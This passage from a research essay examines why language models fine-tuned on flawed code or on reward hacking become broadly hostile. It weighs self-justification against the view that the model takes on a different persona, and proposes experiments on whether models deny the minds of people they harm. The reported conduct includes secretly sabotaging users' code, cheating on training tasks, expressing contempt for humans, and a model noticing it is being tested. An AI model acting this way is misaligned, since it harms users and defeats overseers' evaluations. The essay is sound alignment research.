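The model learned to write code that would hurt its users before it voiced contempt for people, which fits the claim that dehumanization serves to justify harm already done. Having an excuse also seemed to prevent this hostility. When the researchers trained models on the same flawed code but had the users ask for it, for example to teach a class, the models did not become hostile in the same way.

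*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar finding that an Anthropic team reported in November 2025. Models that learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning went on to other kinds of misconduct. Telling the models during training that the cheating was acceptable reduced this spread by 75 to 90%. Dissonance theory similarly predicts that people change their attitudes less when they have a good excuse for what they did.

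### Self-justification or a different character

Another explanation is that training changes which character the model imitates. Language models learn to write like many kinds of people, and developers then train them to write like a helpful assistant. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes a theory called the Persona Selection Model, in which training on bad behaviour works like evidence about the assistant's character. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's code is probably malicious in other ways, so the model starts to write as a malicious person would.

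This explains the effect of permission without assuming any discomfort. Helpful people as well as malicious ones would give flawed code to a teacher who asked for it, so supplying it is weak evidence about the assistant's character. Some psychologists think people work similarly. Self-perception theory, an old rival of dissonance theory, holds that people infer their attitudes from their actions and need not feel bad first.

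A change of character explains the range of bad answers better than an attempt to justify harm does. Someone who wants to excuse sabotaging a customer's code might decide that the customer was careless, but praising Nazis doesn't make the sabotage look better. Betley and colleagues also got hostile answers from models fine-tuned on sequences of numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Continuing a list of numbers hurts nobody, so there was no harm to justify in that case.

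The effect of permission is also hard to explain as self-justification. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that told it to do so but to answer everything else truthfully and helpfully. When they later asked it unrelated questions with the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers were harmful or hostile if it had been trained on its own earlier wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had been trained on another model's. If the prompt had worked as an excuse, repeating it should have kept the model's behaviour good, but it seems to have become a cue for the bad character. These experiments were small and didn't use reinforcement learning, so they don't show that Anthropic's models have the same problem.

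Models also tend to describe themselves as worse after this kind of training. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or flawed code, then asked them whether they were, for example, good or evil, or honest or dishonest. On a scale where 1 is worst, the average self-rating rose from 0.04 to 0.53, then fell to 0.19 after further training on correct answers. People justify harm so that they can still feel decent, but these models stopped claiming to be decent. In this they resemble the people who felt less human after lying or cheating, though a model imitating a villain would also describe itself as one.

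Weckauff and colleagues found more mixed results when they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad advice or code. They asked each version whether it was more like a well-behaved AI or a harmful one. The versions trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice picked the harmful AI at least 96% of the time. Those trained on flawed code and bad legal and security advice always picked the well-behaved one, although they also gave many harmful answers. The flawed-code version recognized 97% of its harmless answers as its own but only 14% of its most harmful ones.

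A preliminary analysis of the models' internal activity suggests that harmful behaviour and self-description are separate, so training may have changed the behaviour and mostly missed the self-description. That could explain why this second group resembles people who do harm and go on thinking well of themselves. The fine-tuned models also rated their most harmful answers as less harmful than an independent judge did, much as Brock and Buss's students underestimated the shocks they had given. But the models were just as lenient about other models' harmful answers, which they had no reason to excuse.

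A change of character therefore explains these results better than self-justification does. The hostility isn't clear evidence of mind denial either. The claim that AIs should enslave humans implies that people are lesser, but a model can write it while still describing people as having every human feeling. A cruel character might even emphasize how much its victims suffer.

### How to test whether a model denies its victims' minds

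A limited search of recent papers found no study that tests whether a model rates people's minds lower after harming them. Researchers can, however, measure how much mind a model attributes to others. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and Rocca (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire about the minds of animals and objects. They found that safety training, which discourages models from claiming to be conscious, also made them attribute less mind to animals and natural objects. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) reports that models attributed more mind to various beings once their safety training had been bypassed. Training unrelated to harming anyone can therefore change these ratings, so an experiment on harm needs comparison models with similar amounts of other training.

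The experiment could begin within a single conversation. A model manages a simulated warehouse, and a worker is injured after the daily quota goes up. There would be four versions of the story:

- the model chose the higher quota, and the business profited;
- the owner ordered the model to raise it;
- a previous manager raised it, and the model has just taken over;
- the quota stayed the same, and nobody was injured.

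The model then estimates how much the worker would suffer from something unrelated, such as the death of a friend. It also rates how well she can plan, how likeable she is, how much she is to blame for any injury, and how good a manager it has been. If the model attributes less of a mind to her to justify what it did, its estimate of her suffering should be lower in the first version than in the third, where somebody else caused the same injury. Comparing the first version with the second would test whether choice matters.

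To address Cummins and colleagues' objection, the researchers should keep the description of the injury identical in the first three versions and try many wordings of the sentence about who raised the quota. They should also use several models, because 900 runs of GPT-4o show a lot about GPT-4o but are not equivalent to responses from 900 different people.

Because most models would probably answer that every worker feels pain, the researchers could also compare how much profit a model gives up to protect its own workers with how much it gives up to protect another company's, as suggested for the AGI. They should also hide the purpose of the experiment from the model. During Ozer and Nti's pilot study, a version of Claude with memory of earlier chats wrote, "Is this connecting to your reward hacking paper?"

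Any change within a conversation ends when the conversation does, so a second experiment would have to train models. Researchers could fine-tune some copies of a model on many stories in which it profits from overworking people, and other copies on misconduct that hurts nobody or on ordinary management. They would then start new conversations and ask each copy about people's minds. Each kind of training would need several copies, because results can vary widely by chance. On one of Dubiński and colleagues' measures, copies given the same training ranged from 0% to 90%.

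Giving some copies permission to overwork people wouldn't settle much, since both explanations predict that permission reduces the change. Other results would separate them:

| | If the model is justifying the harm | If its character has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whose minds it rates lower | Mainly the workers it overworked | People's in general, or nobody's |
| How it rates itself | About as good as before | Usually worse |
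| After misconduct that hurts nobody | No lower view of workers | Much the same change as after overworking people |

Researchers could also test the character explanation directly. Betley and colleagues cite work that found a "toxic persona" feature inside models, a pattern of internal activity that grows stronger when models are trained on flawed code. They also cite work in which suppressing such patterns greatly reduced the bad behaviour. Researchers could suppress the toxic persona feature in a model trained to overwork people. If the model still rated those workers' minds lower, a change of character would be a much less likely explanation.
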